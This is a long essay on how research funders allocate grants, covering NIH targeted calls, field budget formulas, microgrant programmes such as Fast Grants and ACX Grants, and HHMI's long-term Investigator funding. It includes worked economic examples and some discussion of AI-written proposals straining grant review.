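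Mari Moora, a former council panel member, blames AI for much of the increase. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, she says that many recent proposals were dull, poor and apparently machine-written, and that some cited sources that do not exist. But the council also widened eligibility for the 2027 call, from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. That change cannot explain the 22 per cent rise in the previous call, or the 37 per cent rise between 2024 and 2026 in applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. AI probably explains part of the increase, but nobody has separated its effect from that of tighter research budgets elsewhere.

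Funders have struggled to find a response that researchers will accept. The ERC (2026) announced longer waiting periods for unsuccessful applicants, then withdrew most of them within two weeks after more than 1,000 scientists protested (Times Higher Education, *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*). In a British cybersecurity competition, AI rejected half the applications before any person had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, the organisers promised to look at all of them again. Kristiina Tõnnisson, head of the Estonian Research Council, told ERR News that funders across Europe are considering both AI ranking and lotteries. AI ranking would save reviewers' time, but Moora fears it would favour familiar ideas.

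Another option, suggested by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, is to give less weight to the proposal and more to the applicant's team and previous work, which are harder to fake than prose. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, find this reasonable but point out that a track record partly reflects earlier funding. A young researcher needs time and money to produce the study or dataset that would prove her competence. They propose small preparation grants for people who have a good question but not yet the data or partners to compete.

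## Money reserved for a field or a group

Competitions and lotteries both let applicants choose their topics. If few applicants propose to study brain tumours in children, a funder that wants more of this work can reserve money for it. This is called categorical funding, and the funder still has to choose recipients within the category.

### Targeted calls at the NIH

In NIH's open competition, a scientist may propose anything that fits the agency's broad mission. In a targeted call, or "request for applications", an NIH institute announces a narrow topic and usually reserves $2 million to $3 million for it. NIH convenes a separate panel to review the applications. A pharmacologist who answers a call on treatments for opioid abuse therefore competes only with others who answered it. If she loses, she can revise her proposal but must resubmit it through the open competition. *The Elasticity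 of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses the existence of both systems to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

NIH staff told Myers that some calls begin with political pressure. Members of Congress regularly ask for research on specific diseases when they pass NIH's budget, and those diseases often appear in later calls. NIH tends to broaden these requests. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, its call for a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Staff also use calls to fill gaps where NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the mental health institute, said the purposes of calls included supporting risky work that might do badly in ordinary review and fields that researchers had neglected. Scientists have mostly chosen not to work on such topics, so a call has to overcome some reluctance.

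NIH is now issuing fewer calls. NIH (2026) still wants them for specific scientific gaps and urgent public health needs, but says their narrow scope can limit researchers who have unexpected ideas. It publishes a list of priorities in place of many calls, which NIH's *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) presents as part of a shift towards broad competitions. The listed topics "may or may not have dedicated funding" (NIH, *Highlighted Topics*). Listing a topic without dedicated funding can show scientists that NIH welcomes ideas they already have, but it gives them little reason to take up new ones.

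### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Myers needed a measure of how far each call lay from a scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine that scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, as

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) *w*(*j*, *b*), with *w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) / √*f*(*j*).

The sum runs over all topics *j*. The weight *λ* rises with the number of times document *x* mentions the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is in the whole literature. If one paper in 10,000 mentions Zika and one in 100 mentions mice, a shared interest in Zika counts a hundred times as much as an equally strong shared interest in mice.

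He then looked at which scientists applied to each of 453 calls from 2006 to 2009. In his model, a scientist applies if the money she can expect, given the likely number of rivals, outweighs the time and effort of applying and changing direction. Suppose a $1 million call attracts 2 per cent of the scientists who work close to its topic, and a $4 million call attracts 2 per cent of those who work somewhat further away. If the calls are otherwise alike, the extra $3 million just makes up for the extra distance.

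Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from her earlier work takes about four times as much expected funding. One standard deviation is a small change of topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. An abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

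Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, also expresses the result in dollars. A scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing her research by 30 per cent, which is more than the entire budget of a typical call. Changes of that size are common in the data, so presumably many scientists make them for their own reasons. The $4 million figure applies to scientists whom the funder has to persuade.

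A scientist who changes topic may need new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Her years of specialised training also lose some of their value, and she may prefer her old topic. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) finds that researchers who move further from their past work have less impact, at every career stage and under different kinds of funding. The penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people into new areas. A funder may therefore pay more to move a researcher and get less from her than if she had stayed on her old topic. That can still be worthwhile if the new topic matters enough.

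The calls did change winners' work. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A call seems to lead to a few years of work on a topic, so a funder that wants a lasting field probably has to keep paying.

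### Who answers a call

According to the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's results, a scientist's decision to apply depends much more on how close the call is to her earlier work than on the call's size. Most applicants therefore already work on related topics.

The most productive people are likely to be hard to attract. Suppose two neuroscientists could both do good work on childhood brain tumours. One has a project going well and a strong chance of renewing her grant, while the other has run out of ideas and just lost his funding. A call for proposals on these tumours offers them the same money, but she would have to give up far more to take it. He is therefore more likely to apply, and a panel that sees only a competent proposal may not realise that the call has attracted the weaker of the two. The same could happen when a funder tries to bring machine learning researchers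 into AI safety.

Myers's published paper, however, concludes that more productive scientists pursue these grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost of targeting. The productive neuroscientist in the example might apply because she runs a large laboratory and can add a project without dropping one, or because she has an unusual idea that ordinary reviewers dislike. But the advantage is uncertain. The paper's 2018 draft found only that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. A scientist who is productive in general may also be less so on the topic of the call, which is what the funder is paying for.

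A narrow category also leaves the funder fewer people to choose from. If the funder supports six of a call's twelve applicants, it gains much less from selection than it would by choosing the best tenth of a larger pool. The call's applicants would have to be better on average to make up the difference.

Applicants can also relabel work they already planned to do. A chemist who studies how drugs bind to opioid receptors may add two paragraphs about addiction and submit the same experiments to a call for research on opioid abuse. Suppose that two-thirds of a $3 million call goes to projects like hers, which would have won money in the open competition anyway. The call has then added only $1 million of research on opioid abuse. The other $2 million frees the same amount in the open competition for other work, but the funder has not got the change of direction it wanted. It will probably overestimate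 the call's effect, because every project it funded has a title that fits the topic.

The finding that winners' papers moved closer to the calls' aims is evidence that winners did more than relabel their work. It is not conclusive, because the algorithm compares the terms that documents use, so a winner who wrote up her old experiments in the language of the call would also seem to have moved. A funder can reduce the problem by asking applicants what they would do without the money, though they have a strong incentive to say they would do something else.

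Funders could also offer grants specifically to help scientists change their laboratory's focus. Myers knew of no grant with this purpose. It could cover a year of retraining or a new instrument.

### What a whole category returns

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimates what companies invent when an area of medical research gets more NIH money. Simply comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones could mislead. After the success of the cancer drug Gleevec, for example, both NIH and companies may have put more money into the cell signalling research behind it. Patents in that area would then have risen along with NIH funding even if the funding had achieved nothing.

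They therefore defined an area as one disease, studied with one kind of science, in one year. They identified the disease by the institute that paid for a grant, and the science by the study section that reviewed it. At the time, except in unusual cases, an institute had to fund applications in order of their rank within their own study sections until its money ran out, so it could not skip down the list to favour a promising area. Luck therefore affected which areas received more money when their applications were close to the funding line.

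Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with ten cancer applications for $2 million each, five on either side of the line. Five are on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. If chance decides who wins this close to the line, half of each area's applications should succeed on average, bringing it $5 million. In the example, two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications win. Cell signalling therefore gets $4 million, a "windfall" of minus $1 million, and tumour physiology gets $6 million, a windfall of plus $1 million. The study used these windfalls to isolate the part of each area's funding that was unrelated to its promise. It also controlled for lasting differences between areas and for yearly changes in each disease and each science.

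An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The count includes patents that cite research similar to the NIH-funded work, even if they do not cite that work itself. Including them helps show whether NIH money increased the total number of patents or only replaced research that companies would have funded anyway.

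About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A charity that funds diabetes research to get diabetes treatments would be disappointed by this. But for a government that cares about health in general, choosing a slightly wrong category does less harm than it seems to.

Patents are also a rough proxy for what the public gains. *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* (Ouellette, 2018) points out that the true return could be higher, because firms may build on work they do not cite, or lower, because they may cite papers that did not influence them. Patents also vary widely in value, so 2.7 patents could be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

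The estimate supports spending more on a research area but gives little guidance on whom to fund within it. If $10 million went to five laboratories and one of them produced all the resulting patents, the average would be the same as if all five had contributed equally. The windfalls also come from applications near the funding line, which reviewers were least able to tell apart. The study excluded targeted calls because separate panels reviewed them, so it measures the effect of more open-competition money in an area. A narrow call that has to attract researchers may have a different effect. A funder also could not judge a single call by counting its patents, because at the study's rate a call worth $2 million to $3 million would lead to between 0.5 and 0.8 of a patent.

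### Reserving money for early-career researchers

A funder can also reserve money, or relax its standards, for a group of people. NIH institutes weigh career stage partly to sustain the research workforce, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*. Researchers don't have to change topic to qualify, so funding by career stage avoids the switching costs that Myers measured. It is also harder for them to misrepresent the date of their doctorate than to relabel a project, though those near an eligibility cutoff may hurry or delay an application.

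Junior scientists have few other ways to pay for a first laboratory. Some universities give new staff generous start-up money, but Azoulay and Li point out that most have limited means to support researchers who lack outside grants. If outside funders left this support to universities, young scientists at poorer universities would have fewer chances, whatever their ability.

Funders also have less evidence about younger scientists. Suppose a sixty-year-old and a thirty-two-year-old are equally productive, but the older one has eighty papers and the younger has two. A careful reviewer can be confident that the older scientist is far above average, but has to estimate that the younger one is closer to average because two papers are so little evidence. If the funder takes only the highest estimates, it will always choose the older scientist and never find out how good the younger one is. Some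 early grants are worth making for what the funder learns, especially if it can follow them with staged funding. A young recipient who turns out well may also have thirty years to make use of the grant's benefits.

There is little evidence on later results. The Dutch comparison described earlier shows that an early grant helped young scientists raise more money later, but money is an input to research, and the study compared young scientists only with each other. To justify a preference for young scientists, a funder would have to compare those it favoured with the established scientists it turned down as a result. The near-miss study of junior NIH applicants also lacks this comparison.

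Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* proposes an experiment in which NIH would randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators and people with only one grant. NIH could then compare what each track produced, though the benefits of favouring young scientists might take decades to appear.

### Dividing a budget between fields

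A funder that covers many fields has to decide how much each one gets. Reviewers tend to favour their own subjects, so several large funders use a formula. Ottaviani (2020), in *Grantmaking*, analyses the rule

*B*ᵢ = *B* × *a*ᵢ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ),

where *B* is the total budget, *B*ᵢ is the share of field *i* and *a*ᵢ is the number of applications from that field. If chemists send in 30 per cent of the applications, chemistry gets 30 per cent of the money. Every field then has the same success rate. The European Research Council uses this rule, and NIH's paylines had the same effect across study sections, because an institute that funds everything down to the 10th percentile funds about a tenth of each section's applications.

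The rule looks fair and leaves little room for political meddling. Its weakness is that the number of applications depends partly on how accurately reviewers can judge them. In Ottaviani's model, a researcher knows her project's merit, *θ*, but reviewers see only a noisy score, *x* = *θ* + *σε*, where *ε* is random error and *σ* is its size. She applies if her chance of winning times the grant's value to her is at least the cost of applying. A researcher with a mediocre project has almost no chance with accurate reviewers, so she applies only if reviewers are inaccurate enough that she might win by luck.

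These invented numbers show how the model works. Two fields, A and B, each have 1,000 researchers, whose projects are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. A grant is worth $200,000 to a researcher and an application costs her $10,000 in time, so she applies if she has at least a 5 per cent chance of winning. The funder has 120 grants. At first, reviewers in both fields can be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Then reviewing in field B gets worse, and errors there can reach 40 points.

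| | Both fields equally hard to judge | Field A after B becomes harder to judge | Field B after it becomes harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality that applies | 80 | 84 | 68 |
| Applications | 200 in each | 160 | 320 |
| Grants | 60 in each | 40 | 80 |
| Success rate | 30% | 25% | 25% |

The larger errors give researchers in B with projects in the 70s a realistic chance, so they start to apply. Their applications increase B's share of the grants and lower the success rate in both fields, because the total number of grants is fixed. The weakest applicants in A now have less than a 5 per cent chance and stop applying, which reduces A's share further. The process stops when A has 160 applicants and B has 320. By then B has doubled its share relative to A, although nobody's research has changed.

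The average quality of the funded projects falls from 92.8 to 90.2. Worse reviewing would cause some of this decline under any rule. If each field had kept 60 grants, the average would still have fallen to 91.3, so the formula accounts for a little under half of the decline.

If reviewing in field A were perfect, its researchers would eventually stop applying. With a 30 per cent success rate, only the best 60 of its 200 applicants could win, and the other 140, knowing this, would not apply. The formula would then give the field about 18 grants for its 60 remaining applicants, so 42 more would drop out, and this would continue until nobody was left. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, call this the paradox of relative evaluation. Real researchers do not know their rank so exactly, but the example shows why accurate review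 can reduce a field's funding.

They tested the model on a change at the European Research Council. Before 2014, a panel's budget depended on its applications relative to other panels in the same broad domain, such as the life sciences. The council then began comparing each panel with all the others. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60 per cent, and funding for the life sciences fell by 20 per cent. Across panels, a one standard deviation increase in the noise in a panel's reviewing led to a 0.4 standard deviation increase in its applications and its share of the budget.

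This is good support for the mechanism, but noise was not randomly assigned to panels. Social scientists may have applied in greater numbers partly because they had fewer other sources of large grants. A field that gains money this way may also deserve it, since research that divides reviewers can be as valuable as research they agree on. The model implies only that the formula would move the money whether or not the field deserved it.

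A funder can stop the transfer by fixing each field's budget in advance. In the example, field B would still attract 272 applicants instead of 200, but field A would keep its 60 grants. Someone would have to decide how much each field should get, and fast-growing fields would have to wait for that decision. NIH's institutes have more discretion over such decisions now that they no longer rely on paylines.

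## Small, fast grants from private funders

Reserving money for a topic does not guarantee that researchers get it quickly. Typical federal science grants in the United States spend nine to twelve months in review, according to *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. When the first pandemic lockdowns began in March 2020, researchers were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to COVID-19. Fortune (2023) reports that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen decided in a five-minute call to start a faster fund.

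### Three programmes

Collison and Cowen launched Fast Grants in early April 2020 with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. Their article *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, describes the original plan: a short form, a decision within 48 hours and money a few days later. University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020) told its scientists that they should already be working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. A second call had a review team of 20 anonymous biomedical scientists, according to The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*. Recipients had to post their papers as preprints, but their progress updates could be a single paragraph, according to the University of Guelph. The largest awards, at $500,000, were much larger than a typical microgrant, but the form and the review were as light as a microgrant's.

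ACX Grants supports charitable and scientific projects by readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Only some of these projects are research. For the 2025 round, Alexander announced that he would contribute $200,000 and expected about $800,000 from other donors. He discusses a shortlist with volunteer experts and selects the grants, which Manifund, a charity, pays.

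Helium Grants was smaller still. Nadia Asparouhova, a writer and researcher, ran it alone for two years and offered money for almost anything. In *Advice on starting a microgrant program*, she explains that most of the money came from sponsors, about half of whom chose their own recipient. The grants were personal gifts, so she had no paperwork.

| | Fast Grants | ACX Grants, 2025 | Helium Grants |
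|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Form, under 30 minutes | Form, 15 to 30 minutes | Google Form with length limits |
| Reviewer | Panel of biomedical scientists | Alexander, with volunteer experts | Asparouhova or a sponsor |
| Speed | 48 hours (target) | Seven weeks after the deadline (target) | End of each quarter |
| Size of award | $10,000 to $500,000 | $5,000 to $150,000 | About $1,500 on average |
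| Awards | More than 260 researchers | 42 of 654 applications (6.4%) | 26 of about 4,000 applications (0.65%) |

The ACX figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), and the Fast Grants total from Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Fast Grants could not meet demand and paused applications after receiving a very large number of qualified ones.

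Microgrants are quick to apply for but not necessarily easy to get. ACX Grants rejected a larger share of applicants than NIH did for its R01s in 2025, and Helium rejected more than 99 per cent.

### The case for small grants

The argument for microgrants is that they limit the loss on each bad choice when nobody can tell which applicants will do well. If a recipient produces nothing, the funder has lost $20,000, for example, rather than $500,000.

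Splitting a budget into smaller grants does not in itself reduce waste. Fifty grants of $20,000 to people chosen at random waste the same share of $1 million, on average, as two grants of $500,000. Fifty grants do give steadier results. If each grant has a one in ten chance of success, two grants will both fail 81 per cent of the time, while fifty will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But a $20,000 project may have a smaller chance of an important result than a $500,000 one, so this advantage is easy to exaggerate.

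Small grants also justify a short application form. The *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, from an earlier small-grant programme, argues that a demanding application process would not be worthwhile for grants of that size. It also acknowledges that a short form is unfair to projects that are hard to describe briefly.

Under the contest model, short forms may not save much effort, since applicants who want the money may polish their answers for days. The 39 awards that Alexander listed for 2025 average about $42,000, and there were about 16 applicants for each grant. If all applicants were identical and behaved as Myers's formula predicts, each would have put in effort worth about $2,500, or 50 hours at $50 an hour. Applicants in the first round do not seem to have worked nearly that hard, since Alexander found most of their proposals terribly written. One recounted at length how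 he had the idea, and several spent nearly all their space explaining why a bad thing was bad. Short forms probably do save effort, but they may save less if these grants become prestigious enough for applicants to hire help.

Speed is most valuable when the work is urgent. Getting a COVID-19 test three months earlier can save lives, but the same head start usually adds only a little to the value of a theorem. Public funders can also move quickly. The NSF's RAPID and EAGER programmes usually pay researchers in less than a month because Congress lets the agency skip external peer review for these grants. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, reports that RAPID awards rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020.

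A small grant can be a cheap test. It produces evidence about the recipient that no proposal could contain, and the funder can use that evidence to decide who should get a large grant.

In an example with invented numbers, a funder has $1 million and twenty applicants it cannot tell apart. Five are strong and produce 5 units of output for every $10,000, while the other fifteen produce 1 unit. The average is 2 units, so if the funder picks people at random and spends everything at once, it can expect 200 units.

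Suppose the funder first gives all twenty researchers $10,000 each. This costs $200,000 and yields 40 units. After a year, it looks at who has promising results. Luck affects these results, so only three of the five strong researchers look promising, along with three of the fifteen ordinary ones. The funder divides the remaining $800,000 among these six, who average 3 units per $10,000, and gets another 240 units. The total is 280 units, 40 per cent more than before.

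| | No test | Informative test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers among the six who look promising | – | 3 | 2 |
| Output of the small grants | – | 40 | 40 |
| Output of the large grants | 200 | 240 | 187 |
| Total | 200 | 280 | 227 |
| Total if $10,000 is too little to produce anything useful | 200 | 240 | 187 |

The test can be quite poor and still help. In the first version it helps even though half the people who pass are ordinary and two of the five strong researchers miss out. In the last row, where the small grants yield no useful output themselves, the test pays for itself only if more than 37.5 per cent of those who pass are strong, compared with 25 per cent of the original twenty. A test that falls below that threshold leaves the funder worse off than choosing at random.

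The example also assumes that a funder can learn something about what a researcher would do with $133,000 from what they do in a year with $10,000. That is plausible for software, where one person can build a working version in a few months, but much less so for a laboratory study that would need two years to show anything.

### What recipients say

Most of the evidence on the grants' results comes from the recipients and the people who chose them. The founders' accounts do not compare recipients with similar applicants who were rejected, so they do not show what the recipients would have achieved without the grants.

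*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), published on Marginal Revolution, a blog that Cowen co-writes, reports a survey of grant recipients. Of those who answered, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Another 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by "a few months", which was roughly what the founders had hoped for. The founders also cite SalivaDirect, a successful spit test for COVID-19 from Yale, whose developers could not get timely money from their own School of Public Health.

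The 64 per cent figure is doubtful. Recipients knew that the people asking had given them money, and they could not observe what would have happened without it. Many researchers who narrowly miss an NIH grant find other funding, and some of these recipients might have done so too. The figure is also somewhat at odds with the rule that applicants should already be working on a relevant project, although they could both be true if "the work" meant a new experiment within an existing project.

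Still, a recipient who says that no other money was available in time may well be right, since that claim is more credible for spring 2020 than it would be for a normal year. UC Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals.

Two other survey answers concern the rest of the funding system. Of the respondents, 57 per cent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78 per cent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. A quarter of a 40-hour week is ten hours, more than twice the 4.6 hours that American academics reported on average in the study cited earlier. Fast Grants recipients may run larger laboratories than most academics, or they may have overestimated the time they spent on applications.

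### How one funder judged 656 proposals

Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* is unusually frank about how little Alexander knew in his first round. He had $1.5 million and 656 applications, and people expected answers within a month or two. One applicant wanted $60,000 to run simulations of possible antibiotics, and another wanted the same amount to study how cultures form norms about gender. He could look up how many people die of antibiotic-resistant infections, but he had no way to know whether the simulations had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a drug or practically none.

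For biology, he asked a panel of five people for help. Their ratings correlated at 0.55 with one another, while his guesses correlated at only 0.15 with theirs. This is one of the few measurements any of these programmes has published, and it suggests that an intelligent amateur is a poor substitute for specialists.

If 0.55 is the typical correlation between two panel members, the formula for averaging reviewers gives the average rating of five members a reliability of 0.86. That looks far higher than the reliability of NIH's reviewers, but Alexander's panel had the easier task of judging everything that came in, including hopeless proposals. Its members could also have agreed because they moved in the same circles and shared the same mistakes. Nobody has checked the ratings against how the projects turned out.

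The panel of biologists recommended one project on its scientific merits, but a friend of Alexander's who invests in start-ups then asked why its earlier backers had stopped funding it. He also noticed that an impressive executive had disappeared from its recent reports. The biologists hadn't thought to look for this hidden information, and a 30-minute form was unlikely to reveal it.

After making his other choices, Alexander cancelled the five or six grants he believed in least and gave the money to a group developing oxfendazole, a drug against parasitic worms. The group received $150,000, the largest award listed in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*. Alexander reasoned that a dozen projects were unlikely to be equally good uses of $50,000, so giving them all similar amounts probably reflected his wish to support many causes.

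### What became of the projects

Alexander later asked the first two cohorts for news and published their answers, with his comments, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. It covers 73 projects, which together cost about $3 million. At least 17 entries have no new update from the recipient, although Alexander could sometimes learn what had happened from a website. Some of his requests had gone to spam folders, so a missing update does not always mean that the project failed.

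The oxfendazole group had completed two early safety trials and was collaborating on three NIH-funded trials in patients in Peru. Donors had paid for laboratory and animal studies that support this clinical work. A small funder can therefore be useful alongside a large one, although the update doesn't show that the ACX grant influenced NIH's decision to fund the trials. Manifold, a prediction market site that started with $20,000 from ACX Grants, was later valued at $22 million.

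Other projects failed. A neuroscientist who received $40,000 found the work harder than expected and returned the money. The founders of an open-source vaccine project apparently could not overcome the regulatory and practical obstacles, and Alexander thinks he should have predicted this.

Alexander found the science grants hardest to assess. Many recipients could point to published papers, but he could not tell whether anything useful had changed as a result. One grant paid for a survey on whether the public would accept trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The survey found broad support and a journal published it, but he could not say whether it would lead to any additional trials.

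He also roughly estimated the grants' total value. Companies that began with ACX grants were worth about $50 million, and an investor at that stage might have owned 5 per cent, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be companies. If the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million, and the whole portfolio was worth about four times its cost.

Alexander calls this a sanity check, and it cannot be much more. One company accounts for much of the value, and there is no evidence that the charities did as well as the companies. More importantly, the 5 per cent is what an investor would have owned, not what the grant caused. If Manifold's founders would have built the site anyway, the grant made almost no difference, however much the company was worth.

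One of the cheapest successes was a $5,000 grant from Alexander to a doctoral student at a top university, to help with the cost of interviewing for professorships. The student got a post and now leads AI safety research at a good university. Again, he might have got the post without the money, and this is only one case.

### Networks and personal judgement

Small funders save time by relying on people they know. Alexander recruited his first biology panel from a former girlfriend, two of her friends, a commenter on his blog and someone he had met at a party. Several of the first recipients had written guest posts or comments for him. In 2025, two grants went to projects run by people who also served as evaluators, and an outside funder shared the cost because of the conflict of interest. InfluenceWatch, a website about non-profit organisations, relays a related criticism from a 2020 Washington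 Post article that Fast Grants' quick review favoured scientists with prominent backgrounds and affiliations.

Personal knowledge can be useful, since a friend may know whether an applicant finishes what she starts. But it is available only for some applicants, and a funder who relies heavily on it will tend to pass over equally able strangers. Lack of time makes this worse. Alexander turned down some good ideas in 2025 because his team could not examine them closely enough to feel comfortable, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) gives the same reason for turning down several AI alignment proposals.

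Asparouhova reports that early-stage science funders generally prefer a single enthusiastic reviewer to a majority vote. In a test on rejected conference papers, Wang found no advantage in a lone reviewer's enthusiasm, so there is little evidence for this preference so far. A better argument for relying on individuals is that there can be many of them. An applicant rejected by one small funder can try another with different tastes, while a single national panel gives her one chance.

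That argument works only if the funders judge independently, and Alexander found that they often do not. Some applicants told him that Collison had already backed them, so he gave them priority. Others asked him for any amount, so they could tell richer funders that he supported them. If each funder treats the previous one's approval as evidence, ten grants may depend on one person's hurried guess.

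Alexander thought a small funder should look for people whom others had missed, since otherwise it could do just as well by simply funding prestigious people. But people with strong credentials usually did better than the small, scrappy start-ups he had hoped to discover, although Manifold was an exception. This doesn't prove that the credentialled projects were the better use of his money, because they may also have had the best chance of getting funded elsewhere. To compare the two groups properly, he would need to know what each would have done without his grants.

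### Costs that do not shrink with the grant

A biologist takes about as long to judge whether a $10,000 experiment makes sense as to judge a $1 million one. If an expert assessment costs $2,000 in time, that is 4 per cent of a $50,000 grant but more than an average Helium grant.

Applicants' time adds up in the same way. If each of Helium's 4,000 applicants spent 20 minutes on the form and their time was worth $30 an hour, they would have used $40,000 worth of time, slightly more than the total value of the 26 grants. At the same rates, the 654 ACX applicants in 2025 would have used about $6,500 worth, less than half a per cent of the money they were competing for. A programme with a short form can therefore still be inefficient if the awards are tiny and thousands of people apply.

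Testing researchers also costs money. In the example with twenty researchers, the funder assessed everyone's results for free. If it spent $5,000 assessing each researcher, it would have $100,000 less for the larger grants, and the gain from testing would fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

Running a small grant program can be a burden for the person in charge. Asparouhova says that Helium did not take many hours but felt like a lot of responsibility, and she put it on indefinite hiatus after two years. Alexander found even paying people difficult, because PayPal charged 2 to 3 per cent and his bank capped transfers. He has since passed that work to Manifund, which is also handling a $1 million round of similar-sized grants for reducing risks from AI. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists the reviewers by name. Recipients who want a second grant depend on the funder staying interested.

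### Whether a small grant can change a career

A researcher cannot leave a job for $1,500, and even $50,000 rarely covers a year of salary and equipment. The 2021 essay *Grants Only Go So Far* argues that small grants suit projects one person can do alone. Larger funders want evidence that an applicant can manage a team, which she can't provide if she has never had the money to hire one. Many projects therefore start on a small grant and then stall. The essay also points out that a recipient with six months of money is already thinking about her next job or grant, so she will choose work that her next funder will like.

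One ACX project shows the difficulty. A team received $17,000 to study beetles that can digest plastic, and isolated twenty kinds of gut bacteria that seemed able to attack it. Journal reviewers asked for more laboratory tests before accepting the team's paper, but the team could not finish them in time. The team decided to put the money set aside for publication fees towards the tests and submit the paper elsewhere.

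For some recipients, the money may not be the main benefit. A number of Helium applicants told Asparouhova that the validation mattered more to them. Alexander even lets people apply for a $1 grant if they want only the publicity and contacts, but he approves very few of these applications because an endorsement that anyone could get would be worth little. If recognition is the main benefit, a funder could provide it more cheaply than by making grants. The recognition would also help winners partly at the expense of those who don't win.

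The essay's suggested remedy is to promise a specific larger sum if the recipient reaches a specific milestone. Fast Grants planned follow-on money for promising early results, and ACX Grants has supported a few groups more than once, including an Australian AI policy organisation in all three rounds. Neither programme has committed to the full sequence in the example, in which the funder tests everyone first and keeps most of its money for those who do well.

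Testing whether microgrants work would not be very expensive. Alexander already asks recipients to fill in a short progress form every few years, and he could send the same form to shortlisted applicants he rejected. If he chose at random among the applicants he found hardest to separate, as in a partial lottery, the funded and unfunded groups would differ only by chance, apart from the grant. If 60 per cent of funded projects and 40 per cent of unfunded ones were still active after a year, he would need about 95 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is more than two rounds' worth of grants at the present size. Several small funders could reach that number sooner by asking the same questions and pooling the answers.

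## Funding people for years at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private charity that funds biomedical research in the United States, tries to free researchers from the pressure to please their next funder. It picks a small number of scientists with strong records, puts them on its payroll and supports them for seven years at a time, whatever they decide to study.

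### The present terms

HHMI calls these scientists Investigators. They keep their university posts and laboratories, but the institute employs them and pays their salary, benefits and research budget. They can also ask for expensive equipment. Applicants must have held their first independent faculty post for at least seven years, and there is no upper limit on career stage. An Investigator can renew the term any number of times. HHMI's scientific leaders decide on each renewal after a panel reviews the scientist's work, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*.

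Each new Investigator receives roughly $11 million over the seven years, Harvard Medical School reports, or nearly $1.6 million a year. GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* describes a recent cohort of 26, who joined more than 250 others. The institute now holds the competition every five years, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*. In 2018 HHMI chose fewer than 3 per cent of 675 eligible applicants, or at most 20 people, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*.

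HHMI awards funding competitively, but on different criteria from NIH, whose reviewers score a specific project and no longer score the applicant. In notes for HHMI applicants, UC Davis Health advises scientists used to NIH to write as though the money were already unrestricted, and to describe two or three broad directions, each about the size of one R01, instead of a list of aims. An Investigator whose first idea fails in year two can therefore drop it without breaking a promise to the funder.

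### Why early failure has to be affordable

The economic argument for funding people this way comes from Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011). He models a worker who can shirk, repeat a known method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, it is better than the known one and she can keep using it. Whoever pays her sees successes and failures but not which method she chose, so this is a problem of hidden action.

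Let *p* be the known method's chance of success in any period. Let *q* be the new method's chance on the first attempt, and *s* its chance on the second attempt if the first succeeded. Manso assumes that *q* < *p* < *s*. A researcher who starts with the new method keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the known one. Over two periods she can expect

*q* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p*

successes, compared with 2*p* if she plays safe throughout.

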